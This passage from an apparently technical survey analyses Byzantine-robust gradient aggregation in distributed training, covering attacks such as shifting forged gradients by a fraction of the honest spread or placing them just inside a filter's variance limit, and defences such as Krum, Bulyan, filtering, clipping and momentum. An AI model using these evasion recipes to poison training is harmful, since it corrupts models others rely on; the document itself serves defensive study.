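In their experiments Baruch and colleagues used 51 participants and the same two network designs as *The Hidden Vulnerability*. With no attack, the accuracies were 96.1% on MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they corrupted 12 participants (24%) and used a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. Krum lost the most accuracy, followed by Bulyan and then the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10 they corrupted only 20% of participants and used a shift of 1 standard deviation, with these results:

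| Rule | Loss of accuracy under attack | Accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The losses must be relative to 59.6%, since subtracting 66 percentage points would give a negative accuracy. Krum's result also matches another of their experiments, in which every participant applied the same shift and accuracy fell to 20.9%. Because Krum chose the forged vector, a fifth of the participants had as much influence as all of them would have had. Even with 5% of participants corrupt, Krum lost a third of its accuracy.

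Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its first stage tends to keep the forgeries. If 12 of the 51 vectors are corrupt, all 12 can be among the 27 that reach the second stage. Bulyan's guarantee, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues define it, doesn't rule this out in practice, because it requires only that each coordinate of the result be close to that coordinate in some honest gradient. A forged value within the honest spread will usually be close to an honest value, but that honest value can be a standard deviation from the mean.

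The plain mean came out best because it diluted the attack. When a fifth of the vectors shift by one standard deviation, the average shifts by only 0.2 standard deviations. This is not a safe defence, because a single participant can move a plain mean anywhere, and Baruch and colleagues note that an attacker could assign one machine to do so. Much cruder interference can also do damage. In *Flag Aggregator* (Almasi, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), accuracy under plain averaging dropped heavily when one, two or three of 15 participants sent random gradients.

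These experiments show that the weakness can be exploited in practice at a million parameters, but they do not show that the damage grows with √d. The damage was greater in the larger network, but that network also had a harder task. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, because honest participants disagree more about difficult images, which lets the attacker deviate further. Isolating the effect of dimension would require varying the size of the network while holding the task and the relative spread of the gradients fixed.

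### When a bounded error reverses the step

The following month, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) explained in *Fall of Empires* why a bound on the bias may not be enough. A small training step reduces the loss only if the computed average is at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the true gradient. If the permitted bias is larger than the gradient, the average can point in the opposite direction even when the bias is within the bound. This is most likely to happen late in training, because the gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum but the disagreement among honest participants does not.

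One example has three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. Two attackers add −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is an honest value but has the opposite sign from the honest mean.

They also prove a general version for when honest participants outnumber Byzantine ones by exactly one. If 12 of 25 participants are Byzantine and send very low values, the median in each coordinate is the lowest of the 13 honest values. Its average is negative whenever the mean is positive but smaller than σ/√12, or about 0.29σ. This threshold falls as the share of Byzantine participants falls, and it was 0.14σ in the Gaussian example with 10% corrupt.

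Long vectors pointing against the gradient defeat the median, while short ones defeat Krum because they lie close to the honest gradients. Xie and colleagues used this difference to explain why both rules had done well in earlier tests. Blanchard and colleagues had attacked Krum with a very long opposing vector, which it rejects. Yin and colleagues had used relabelled digits, which probably produced gradients on both sides of the honest ones, so their effects on the median partly cancelled out.

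Xie and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on CIFAR-10. Of the 25 participants, 12 (48%) were Byzantine in the tests of the median and 11 (44%) in the tests of Krum. The attack began only after the network had made some progress. In accuracy curves averaged over ten runs, training with either rule failed when the attack was suited to that rule. Training with the median stalled even when the attackers sent only zeros. But both Byzantine shares are close to the most that any rule can withstand, so these results are less informative about realistic attacks than those in *A Little Is Enough*, where the share was 20%.

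### Averaging each participant's gradients over time

All three attacks use disagreement among honest participants as cover. Karimireddy and colleagues, in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), proposed to reduce it with momentum, a standard technique that averages gradients over time. At step t each participant sends

m_t = β·m_{t−1} + (1 − β)·g_t,

where g_t is its latest gradient and β is a number just below 1. If the true gradient changes slowly, the average preserves it while the random errors of different steps partly cancel. For independent errors, the standard deviation falls by a factor of √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is 0.23 when β = 0.9.

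In the earlier example, forging 10% of the vectors would then move the median by 0.032 in each coordinate instead of 0.14. The median falls from 0.1 to 0.068, so the step goes in the right direction but is a third shorter than it should be. The bias is still proportional to √d, but momentum reduces the spread that √d multiplies, which may be enough to keep the gradient larger than the error.

Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with a rule called centred clipping. The server starts from a guess, such as the result of the previous round. If a vector lies farther than a set distance from the guess, the server pulls it in to that distance, then averages all the vectors. A forged vector beyond that distance therefore can't shift the average more than one placed exactly at it. Against a variety of attacks, the combination consistently outperformed every other rule they tested. Clipping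 reached good accuracy even without momentum and was not sensitive to the exact clipping distance.

Momentum is harder to use when participants come and go. A company's machines can average their gradients over hundreds of steps, but a phone that takes part once has only one gradient to send. Momentum also lags when the true gradient changes quickly, because old gradients stay in the average.

### How many participants an attacker can control

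Another reply is that the attacks assume too many attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, examined untargeted attacks under conditions typical of production federated learning. They found that when a realistic share of participants is compromised, around 1% or less, the attacks do little, even against simple defences that need little computation. In a system with a million phones, an attacker would have to compromise 10,000 to reach 1% and 200,000 to reach 20%.

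The arithmetic of the median supports them. With 1% of the vectors forged, the median in the example moves by only 0.013 per coordinate. Over a million coordinates, this gives a shift of length about 13, compared with a gradient of length 100. Random selection also protects the server. If it picks 50 phones per round and 1% of all phones are compromised, six rounds in ten will include no attacker. Only about one round in 7,000 will include five or more attackers, and five is the 10% share that reversed the step in the example.

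Krum benefits least from this because it returns a single vector. Baruch and colleagues point out that only one participant has to submit the forged vector, although the attacker needs a few more to estimate the mean and spread of the honest vectors.

The critique is convincing for large systems such as a phone network with millions of users, where an attacker needs thousands more devices for each extra percentage point. It is much weaker for open training projects. In *Agora*'s run, 20% of the 330 contributor nodes would be 66, which a well-funded attacker could plausibly supply unless the organisers had some way to limit how many nodes one person can register. Shejwalkar and colleagues also concentrate on attacks that ruin overall accuracy, so a low share of attackers is less reassuring if the aim is a backdoor.

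### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Krum has done badly in recent tests. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a defence and compares it with eight existing ones under seven kinds of attack, over more than 56,000 training rounds. The tests used CIFAR-10 but gave each participant a very uneven mix of classes, as might happen if each phone held one person's photographs. Krum's accuracy averaged 26 to 28% across the attacks, which was better than the 10% expected from random guessing but worse than the accuracy of simple coordinate-wise medians.

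The uneven data explains much of this. Krum assumes that honest vectors form one tight group. When participants hold different classes, their gradients form several groups, and Krum may switch between them or select a forgery that lies between them. Such an experiment therefore combines the effects of the attack and of disagreement among honest participants, and does not isolate the effect of dimension.

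SpectralKrum is meant to improve Krum by applying it in far fewer dimensions. It uses past rounds to estimate the directions in which honest training tends to move, typically 20 to 100 of them, and compares participants only along those. This helped against some attacks, including ones designed to evade methods of this type. But it had no consistent advantage over simpler rules when the attacker sent the honest mean minus a multiple of the spread, which is essentially the 2019 attack of Baruch and colleagues. Tripathi and colleagues say they are not offering SpectralKrum as a universal defence.

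Krum on its own is now hard to recommend. MultiKrum is easier to recommend because Bareilles and colleagues have proved it robust, but their guarantee limits the bias only relative to the total variance, which is a million in the worked example. With 10 Byzantine participants out of 100, MultiKrum's κ of at least 0.5 would permit a bias of about 707, and even the lowest κ possible for any rule, 0.125, would permit 354. The mean gradient in that example has length 100, so a rule can satisfy the guarantee and still send training in the wrong direction.

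## What the dimension-independent bound asks of the data

Filtering can avoid this trouble, but only under certain conditions on the data. Its bias is at most of order σ√ε, where ε is the fraction of corrupt vectors and σ² is the largest variance of the honest vectors in any one direction. The number of coordinates d does not appear in this bound, but σ² can itself grow with d. With σ = 1 and 20% of the vectors corrupt, the bound is 0.45 at any dimension. The theorems behind this figure assume far more vectors than coordinates, whereas a training step may average only 100 vectors with a million coordinates each, which raises the bound to about 45.

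### Variance in one direction and in all of them

Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy (2023), in *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians*, define the effective rank, also called the effective dimension, as the total variance over all d coordinates divided by the largest variance in any direction. It equals d when the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 when all the variation lies along a single line.

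If every coordinate has a variance of 1, the total variance is d, but the largest directional variance can be anything from 1 to d. Suppose the honest gradients are identical except that each has a single random number, with standard deviation 1, added to all its coordinates. Each coordinate then has a variance of 1, but the shifts add up along the diagonal, where the variance is d. So σ is √d, and filtering's bound grows with d even though d does not appear in its formula. With a million coordinates, σ is 1,000 and the bound at ε = 0.2 is 447, no better than the trimmed mean's.

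Both kinds of variance matter to a filter. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, proved that for honest data of finite variance its distance from the true mean is at most of order

√(total variance × log r / n) + √(largest directional variance × ε),

where r is the effective dimension and n the number of vectors. (A further small term depends on how often one allows the method to fail.) The part with ε is the familiar σ√ε. The part with the total variance remains even when nobody attacks, and for given data only a larger n reduces it.

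### How many vectors the theorems need

When the variance is 1 in every direction, the mean of n honest vectors typically lies √(d/n) from the true mean. An estimator can guarantee an error of order ε only if this distance is smaller than ε, so n must be at least of order d/ε². For a million parameters and ε = 0.2, that is 25 million vectors in a single training step. For the 72-billion-parameter language model of Lidin and colleagues, it would be 1.8 trillion.

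Theorems about training can require even more data. In *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, Su and Xu (2019) added a filter to gradient descent and proved that it works when the expected loss is bowl-shaped. Their proof requires the total number of training examples to be at least of order d², ignoring logarithmic factors, though order d would be enough if the gradients had thinner tails. For the digit network with 199,210 parameters, d² is about 40 billion, and the MNIST training set has 60,000 images. Su and Xu note in a footnote that by "high-dimension" they do not mean that d is much larger than the number of examples.

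Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy removed these conditions for Gaussian data. Their estimator has an error of order √(total variance/n) + ε√(largest directional variance) for any number of vectors, although computing it takes time exponential in d. They also proved that no estimator can improve on this error by more than a constant factor. So a theorem can hold for a small sample, but its bound must then be large.

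### A hundred vectors in a million dimensions

Take 100 honest vectors with a million independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and let an attacker replace 20 of them. Even before the attack, the mean of the 100 vectors is about

√(1,000,000/100) = 100

from the true mean.

The small sample also upsets the filter's test for excess variance. In a million dimensions, 100 random vectors are almost at right angles to one another, and each lies about 1,000 from the true mean. Along the direction of any one of them, that vector alone contributes 1,000²/100 = 10,000 to the sample's variance, and the other 99 together add about 1. Some directions that combine many vectors have slightly more. The largest directional variance in the sample is about

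(1 + √(d/n))² = 101² ≈ 10,200,

although the variance in the underlying population is 1 in every direction.

A filter set for a variance near 1 will therefore go on deleting honest vectors. To keep them, the trainer has to raise the variance limit to about 10,200. σ is then 101, and the bound is 101 × √0.2, or about 45 before constants.

An attacker can exploit the higher limit. Suppose the 20 forged vectors are identical and lie 225 from the true mean. They produce a variance of about 8,100 along their own direction, which is less than the honest vectors produce by chance, so the filter does not remove them. They move the average by 0.2 × 225 = 45. Identical vectors would be easy to spot in other ways, but the attacker could disguise them by adding a little random scatter.

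With plenty of data, filtering's bound would be 0.45 and the trimmed mean's would be √(εd) = 447, larger by a factor of √d, or 1,000. With 100 vectors, the bounds are 45 and 447, and the factor is only √n, or 10. Once the parameters far outnumber the vectors, adding more parameters no longer increases the ratio between a weak aggregator's bound and a strong one's.

A factor of ten can still decide whether a step helps. In the earlier example of a small shift in every parameter, the honest gradient had a length of 100. A shift of 45 directly against it leaves 55 in the right direction, while a shift of 447 reverses the step. The constants also matter, because the looser version of the filter that Choudhary and colleagues describe may stop at nine times the honest variance, which would let the attacker shift the average by about 135 and still reverse the step.

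As with Krum, averaging each participant's gradient over a larger batch helps by shrinking σ. Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, analysed filtering of such gradients when up to a quarter of participants are corrupt. Larger batches shrink a term in their error bound that is proportional to d divided by the number of participants. In the example, cutting the 45 to 0.45 would take 10,000 examples per participant, or a million per step, one for each parameter. The trimmed mean's bound would fall by the same factor, so the ratio between the two bounds would stay at ten. Larger batches also don't reduce the error caused by real differences between participants' data, which Data and Diggavi's bound covers in a separate term.

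### When a few directions dominate

If the honest vectors instead have a standard deviation of 1 in only 50 directions and hardly vary in the other 999,950, the effective dimension is 50, even though the network still has a million parameters. The mean of 100 honest vectors is then only √(50/100) = 0.71 from the true mean. The largest directional variance in the sample is about (1 + √(50/100))², or 2.9, so filtering's bound is 0.76. The bound would be about the same for a billion parameters if the effective dimension stayed at 50.

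The trimmed mean's bound also falls, to √(0.2 × 50) = 3.2, because the total variance is only 50. If the true gradient has a length of 2, sampling noise and the attack together can move the filter's estimate by about 1.5, so the step still goes in the right direction. The trimmed mean's bound is larger than the gradient's length, so it doesn't rule out a step in the opposite direction.

The gap between the two rules has nevertheless narrowed, from a factor of ten to about four. Ignoring constants, the trimmed mean's bound divided by filtering's is

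1 / (1/√r + 1/√n),

where r is again the effective dimension. This can never exceed √r or √n, whichever is smaller. Strong aggregators have a large advantage only when the honest vectors spread out in many directions and there are also many of them.

The table shows this calculation for a million parameters and ε = 0.2. The bounds for the two rules ignore constants and give the distance from the honest sample's own mean.

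| Total variance | Effective dimension | Vectors | Sampling noise in the honest mean | Filtering | Trimmed mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 25 million | 0.2 | 0.54 | 447 | 830 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 45 | 447 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 108 | 447 | 4 |

The last row shows that a low effective dimension helps only if the total variance is also low. Its honest vectors are as long as those in the first two rows, but all their variance lies in 50 directions, with 20,000 in each. This makes filtering's bound worse than when the variance is spread evenly.

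### The true mean and the honest sample's own mean

An estimator can target the true mean, which is the gradient over all possible examples, or the mean of the honest vectors that the participants drew. The true mean is the natural target in classical statistics. In training, the honest sample's mean is often the better target, because the trainer would have used it if there were no attacker. Its sampling error also changes direction from step to step, while an attacker can push the estimate in the same direction every time.

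Su and Xu use a lemma from earlier work that bounds the distance to the honest sample's mean by order σ√ε for ε up to a quarter. The bound holds for any number of vectors because σ² in the lemma is the largest directional variance of the honest sample itself. The 45 in the example comes from this bound. Adding the sampling error of 100 gives a distance of at most 145 to the true mean.

The two targets are easy to confuse when reading the formula of Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia. In the example, the part that depends on ε is 0.45, but the attacker can do more harm than that. The much larger part for sampling noise is an upper limit on the error from every source, so it also leaves room for error the attacker causes, as with the 20 identical vectors.

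A better algorithm could not bring the 45 down to 0.45 for this second target. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, looked for the most accurate robust estimate of the honest sample's mean, which they needed for a problem in data privacy. For Gaussian data with a variance of 1 in every direction, and writing η for the corrupted fraction, they achieve an error of order

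η√log(1/η) + √(ηd/n).

Bringing this down to order η√log(1/η) requires roughly d/η vectors instead of d/η², or 5 million instead of 25 million at η = 0.2. With 100 vectors, the formula again gives about 45. This method is not computationally efficient. The efficient method in the same paper has a different error rate and needs at least as many vectors as dimensions, so it does not apply to the example.

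Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, proved a matching lower bound. They define empirical sensitivity as the furthest that an estimator's output can move when an attacker changes a fraction η of the sample. For Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction, any estimator whose error on clean data is of order √(d/n), like the plain mean's, has an empirical sensitivity of at least order

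η + √(ηd/n).

The larger part follows from an argument that needs no malicious vectors. An accurate estimator must follow the true mean wherever it lies, and Iverson and colleagues show that its output must therefore vary from one honest sample to another, with a total variance of order d/n. In the example that is about 10,000. If we split the 100 vectors into five blocks of 20 and replace one block at a time with fresh honest vectors, the Efron–Stein inequality shows that the estimator's variance is at most half the sum of the five mean squared changes in its output. The mean squared change must therefore average at least 4,000 across the blocks, which corresponds to a movement of about 63. Redrawing 20 of the 100 vectors moves the plain mean by the same amount.

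This means that no aggregator, however long it runs, can be as accurate as the plain mean on honest data and also prevent anyone from moving its output by more than 0.45 in the example. A trainer can escape the bound by collecting more vectors or by accepting worse accuracy on clean data. For example, an estimator that always returns zero has no sensitivity. The theorem also assumes equal variance in every direction, so it doesn't cover honest vectors with a low effective dimension.

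Whether the bound measures harm is less clear. Redrawing honest vectors moves the average in a random direction but typically leaves it as close to the true mean as before. The theorem therefore does not show that an attacker can move every accurate estimator by 45 in a direction the attacker chooses. An attacker can do this to the variance filter with the 20 identical vectors, but a better method might be harder to move in a chosen direction.

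### Tests with too few vectors

Theory does not determine the constants, so experiments with small samples are useful. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) compares the plain mean with the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, the trimmed mean, median-of-means, a method that discards the most distant vectors, and several strong aggregators. The strong aggregators include the standard filter, the halving method of Lai and colleagues, and a variant of the filter called quantum entropy scoring, which scores each vector by how far out it lies along all the high-variance directions together, not only the direction of highest variance.

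Their default was 500 vectors in 500 dimensions with 10% corrupt. The published code for the filter stops when the largest variance falls below about 1.7. But honest Gaussian data of this size has a largest variance of about (1 + √(500/500))² = 4, so the filter never saw a sample it could accept until it had deleted almost everything. Anderson and Phillips replaced the limit with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

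where t is a safety margin, which they set to 10. This gives about 6 for the default sample. The formula is for samples with at most 16 dimensions per vector. Their more general version would put the limit at about 12,600 in the example with a million parameters.

The change made a large difference on Gaussian data. These are average distances from the true mean over five runs, in 500 dimensions:

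| Method | 500 vectors | 200 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Filter, old limit | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Filter, new limit | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, old limit | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, new limit | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Halving method | 1.14 | 1.76 |

With 10% of the vectors corrupt, the mean of the uncorrupted ones would be off by about 1.05 on average when 450 remain and 1.67 when 180 remain. The corrected methods thus removed nearly all the error caused by the corruption. When Anderson and Phillips hid the corrupt vectors in a cluster as far from the mean as the uncorrupted ones, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all did considerably worse, even with thousands of vectors. Median-of-means did surprisingly well unless the corrupt share was large.

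These attacks were not designed to defeat the new limit. A cluster at distance √500, or about 22, creates a variance of about 45 along its direction, far above the limit of 6. An attacker who knew the limit could place 50 identical vectors about 7 from the mean. They would pass the test and shift the average by about 0.7, which is a large fraction of the honest sampling error. The experiments show that filters can work with few vectors, but they don't show that filters reach the honest mean against every attacker.

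No method did well when the attacker deleted vectors instead of adding them. Anderson and Phillips deleted the uncorrupted vectors that were most extreme in one direction, testing several fractions including a tenth, and no method beat the plain mean of the remaining vectors. Deletion leaves no outliers for a filter to find, though for Gaussian data it does only limited damage.

They also tested data from real networks, though not gradients. They generated 400 sentences that use the word "field" for farmland and 400 that use it for a branch of study, and passed them through four language models. Each model turns the word into a vector, called an embedding, with 384 to 768 coordinates depending on the model. They then estimated the mean embedding of the farmland sense from samples of 400 vectors, up to 45% of which came from the other sense.

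Quantum entropy scoring came close to the honest sample's mean on all four models, but did much worse without an extra rule that stopped it once it had deleted more than twice the expected share of corrupt vectors. The standard filter failed badly on all four, even with the new limit, and was worse than the plain mean when there was no corruption at all. The halving method was unreliable. Median-of-means and simply deleting distant vectors, which have weaker guarantees, clearly beat the plain mean. In a similar test on 2,048-dimensional embeddings of cat images with some dog images mixed in, quantum entropy scoring again nearly matched the honest mean.

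The filter probably fails because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Anderson and Phillips rescaled the data so that the average variance was 1, but the filter's limit is meant for data with variance 1 in every direction. If a few directions account for most of the variance, honest vectors exceed the limit and the filter deletes them. Yet the same concentration of variance gives the data a low effective dimension, which is what makes the theoretical bound small. Some versions of filtering, including one described by Su and Xu, don't need to know the honest variance in advance. But a better stopping rule may not be enough, since the rule that made quantum entropy scoring work barely helped the standard filter.

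Honest data can also fall into separate groups. Anderson and Phillips tried a mixture of three equally common Gaussian clusters, and the standard filter performed much worse as the corrupt share rose. They suspect it was deleting one of the honest clusters. Uneven data among participants could produce such clusters in training, as in the tests of Krum, and they would be harder to tell from an attack because a training run usually has far more dimensions per vector. The embedding tests with 400 vectors had at most about two dimensions per vector, compared with 10,000 in the worked example.

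## Whether the gradients of real networks meet those conditions

The argument's second premise is that honest gradients meet the theorems' conditions. Most importantly, their variance must be finite in every direction, and small enough that the largest bias filtering can let through is shorter than the gradient. In small image networks the variance appears to be finite, but much of it is concentrated in a few directions, which worsens the bound on that bias. For large language models, researchers have published the total variance, but apparently not the largest variance in any one direction for a whole network.

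### The gradient and its spread

The idea that training is low-dimensional owes much to Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer's *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018). They studied the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. Their networks included a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes. Early in training, the share of the gradient's squared length in the top ten Hessian directions rose close to 1, and those directions then changed slowly.

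This result does not give an effective dimension, because Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the gradient over the whole training set, which is the mean of the gradients of individual examples. The effective dimension depends on how those gradients scatter around the mean, and they could scatter in a million directions even if the mean lay in only ten.

A robust average has to be accurate outside the ten steepest directions too, because training needs the other directions. Robust averaging would be easier if it kept only those ten, where even the coordinate-wise median would be off by only 0.14 × √10 = 0.44 in the Gaussian example. But in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), small networks trained on part of CIFAR-10 stopped improving once the updates kept only their component in the dominant directions. When the updates kept only the remaining component,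 the training loss fell as it had before. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several machines train separately between averages.

### How the variance divides among directions

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, measured the covariance itself. They found that its eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, in which the k-th largest is

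λ_k = λ₁ · k^(−s).

Under this law the effective dimension, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, is 1 + 2^(−s) + 3^(−s) + … + d^(−s).

They estimated s between 1.26 and 1.43 for LeNet, a small convolutional network, across two datasets, which gives an effective dimension of 3 to 4. In the CIFAR-10 version, which has 62,006 parameters, the law puts about a quarter of the variance in one direction and 55% in ten. The largest eigenvalues often lie above the fitted line, and the number that do is usually one less than the number of classes. But even if the top nine for CIFAR-10 were equal and each ten times the size of the tenth, the effective dimension would rise only to about 12.

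A fully connected network trained on MNIST had s ≈ 0.87, and the sum keeps growing with d when the exponent is below 1. It is about 28 for 100,000 parameters and 41 for a million. It would be 113 for a billion if the same law held at that size, but Xie, Tang and colleagues left large transformers, the networks behind language models, to future work. They also found that the power law does not hold with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each coordinate according to its recent gradients, so the figures may not apply when participants send Adam updates instead of raw gradients.

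The measurements on transformers cover only parts of the gradient. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) computed a separate gradient for each of 512 text sequences, in models with up to 3.57 billion parameters, but for one weight matrix at a time. The matrix it mostly used has about 2.6 million entries in the largest model, less than 0.1% of its parameters. Other matrices in the same network showed different degrees of concentration. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) measured the diversity of gradients in language models with 160 and 410 million parameters, using only the first 50,000 parameters of each.

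Other evidence is less direct, and mixed. *Spectra* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, about 1.5% of the directions within a gradient matrix have singular values 10 to 100 times larger than the rest. If the values were equal within each group, that 1.5% would hold between 60% and 99% of the squared length. These figures describe the shape of one gradient, not the differences between examples. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) examines the gradient at the output of Pythia-1B, before it passes back through the network. Fewer than 1,000 components reproduce 70% of it, but reproducing 99.9% takes up to 30,000. So a language model's gradient can have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

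### Comparing the permitted bias with the gradient

The total variance is much better documented. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, published measurements from more than 400 training runs. They report the gradient noise scale, which is

(total variance of single-example gradients) / (length of the true gradient)².

This is the batch size at which the sampling noise in the average has the same length as the gradient. Measuring it takes almost no extra computation when several processors train together, because the gradients on the separate processors are longer than their average by an amount that depends on the total variance.

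In well-tuned language models, the noise scale ended between half a million and a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It reached tens of thousands of images for image classifiers and hundreds for image generators. At a given loss, the noise scale was roughly the same for language models from 22 million to 1 billion parameters, so the noise did not outgrow the gradient as d rose by a factor of about 45. The comparison varied the width of the networks but not their depth, and it relies on a recipe that adjusts the training settings to the width.

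Suppose that n participants together process a batch equal to the noise scale. For 100 participants and a noise scale of a million tokens, that is 10,000 tokens each. The total variance of their gradients is then n times the squared length of the true gradient. The earlier example of a million coordinates has this ratio, with 100 participants, a total variance of 1,000,000 and a gradient of length 100. Ignoring constants, filtering's bound divided by the length of the gradient is

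√ε × (1 + √(n/r)),

where r is the effective dimension, and the trimmed mean's is √ε × √n. For 100 participants this gives:

| Rule | Effective dimension | 20% corrupt | 1% corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 4 | 2.7 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 40 | 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Filtering | 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Filtering | 1,000,000 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | any | 4.5 | 1.0 |

When a figure in the table is above 1, the guarantee does not rule out a step in the wrong direction. If language models had LeNet's effective dimension, the second premise would fail if 20% of the participants were corrupt and hold if 1% were. With an effective dimension in the thousands, the premise would hold in both cases, but only for a filter with a tight variance limit, because a limit of nine times the honest variance triples the filtering figures. Quadrupling the batch size would halve every figure in the table.

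### Heavy tails

These guarantees assume a finite variance. If σ is infinite, so is the error bound σ√ε, and a very large σ makes the bound almost as uninformative. Suppose that one example in 1,000 has a gradient of 1,000 in some direction and the others have 0. The mean is 1 and σ is about 32, so at ε = 0.01 the bound is 3.2, about three times the mean. An estimator that discards the most extreme 1% of the examples returns 0.

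Robust estimation would still be possible with infinite variance, but it would be less accurate. If only the moment of order 1.5 is bounded, the two-population argument of Bahng and Zhang gives an unavoidable error of order ε^(1/3), compared with ε^(1/2) with bounded variance. At ε = 0.01, ε^(1/3) is about 0.22 and ε^(1/2) is 0.1.

Researchers disagree about whether gradients have such tails. Simsekli and colleagues argued in 2019 that gradient noise resembles a family of distributions with infinite variance. Xie, Tang and colleagues replied that this evidence came from comparing the many coordinates of a single gradient. If some coordinates are always large and most are always small, their values have a heavy tail even when none of them changes much from batch to batch. A robust mean depends on the variation between batches, which comparing coordinates within one gradient does not measure.

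They tested both kinds of variation on an untrained LeNet with CIFAR-10 images, in batches of 100. Within single gradients, the coordinates fitted a power law in 82% of cases. Between batches, no parameter fitted a power law, and 67% were compatible with a Gaussian, compared with 57% for a trained network. The remaining parameters fitted neither distribution, and even batches of 1,000 did not bring the Gaussian share near 95%. Averaging 100 examples pushes any finite-variance noise towards a Gaussian, so the test is less informative about single examples, or about a phone that holds only a few examples.

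*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy tails in a small language model trained on web text. It compared batches, which answers the main objection to the 2019 work. But it estimated how heavy the tail is by following Simsekli and colleagues' method, which critics say assumes equal noise in every direction. Gaussians with very different variances can look heavy-tailed when pooled, so the result does not establish infinite variance. Any finite set of training examples has a finite variance anyway, and its size relative to the gradient is what matters in practice.

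### Clipping as a crude robust mean

Clipping limits what any single vector can contribute. The server chooses a length C, shrinks every longer vector to that length, and averages the results:

clipped g = g × min(1, C/‖g‖).

Attackers who control a fraction ε of the vectors can then move the average at most 2εC from the mean of the clipped honest vectors. This bound holds for any data, even data with infinite variance.

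The formula has no d in it, but C has to be comparable to the length of an honest gradient, which is about 1,005 in the example with a million coordinates. Suppose that C is 1,005 and 20% of the participants send vectors of that length pointing directly against the true gradient. Along the gradient, the average is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,005 = −121,

so the step goes the wrong way. With 5% corrupt it would be 45, and the attack reverses the step once the attackers exceed about 9%. Lowering C does not help, because the honest vectors all have nearly the same length and shrink in the same proportion as the forged ones.

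Clipping also distorts honest data. With C = 100, the rare gradients of 1,000 in the earlier example would shrink tenfold, and the mean would fall from 1 to 0.1. Choosing C to balance this error against the error an attacker can cause gives a worst-case error of order √(ε × mean squared length), the same order as the trimmed mean's √(εd) in the main example.

Language-model training commonly clips the gradient after averaging. This prevents a single bad batch from causing an enormous step, but an attacker who controls the average still controls the step's direction.

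### Honest outliers

A vector that lies far from the others may come from an attacker, an unusual user or a rare kind of example. The power-law measurements suggest that filters are prone to confuse attacks with the other two. LeNet had one fewer outlying eigenvalue than the data had classes, and giving the network 100 outputs for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 added none. The directions of greatest variance therefore seem to be largely those that separate the classes, and filters look for outliers along these same directions.

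Suppose that 2% of the examples belong to a rare class, and that their gradients lie 50 units from the rest in a direction where the variance is otherwise 1. They add

0.02 × 0.98 × 50² = 49

to the variance along that direction. A filter with a limit near 1 deletes them all. To keep them, the trainer has to raise the limit to about 50, and an attacker with 5% of the vectors can then place them about 32 units away in some other direction and shift the mean by 1.6.

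Deleting the rare class moves the overall mean by only 1, which is within the bound of σ√ε = 1.6 for this data at ε = 0.05. The guarantee therefore holds even though the network receives no gradient from the rare class and may never learn it.

There is little direct evidence of how much accuracy such groups lose. Overall accuracy hides the damage, since misclassifying every image of a class that makes up 2% of the test set can lower it by only two percentage points. Krum averaged 26 to 28% accuracy in tests by Tripathi and colleagues, which is what a network would score if it recognised only two or three of the ten classes, but attackers may have caused much of that loss.

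### When participants hold different data

Two techniques try to reduce the differences between participants' gradients, including those that larger batches leave in place, before the server aggregates.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, the repair that Allouah and colleagues proposed for Krum and the medians, replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, where f is the number of attackers. An honest participant's mixture consists mostly of honest vectors, so the mixtures lie closer together than the originals and the next rule has less room to choose badly. Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, give the guarantee for a rule whose robustness coefficient is κ. After mixing, the coefficient is at most

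8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

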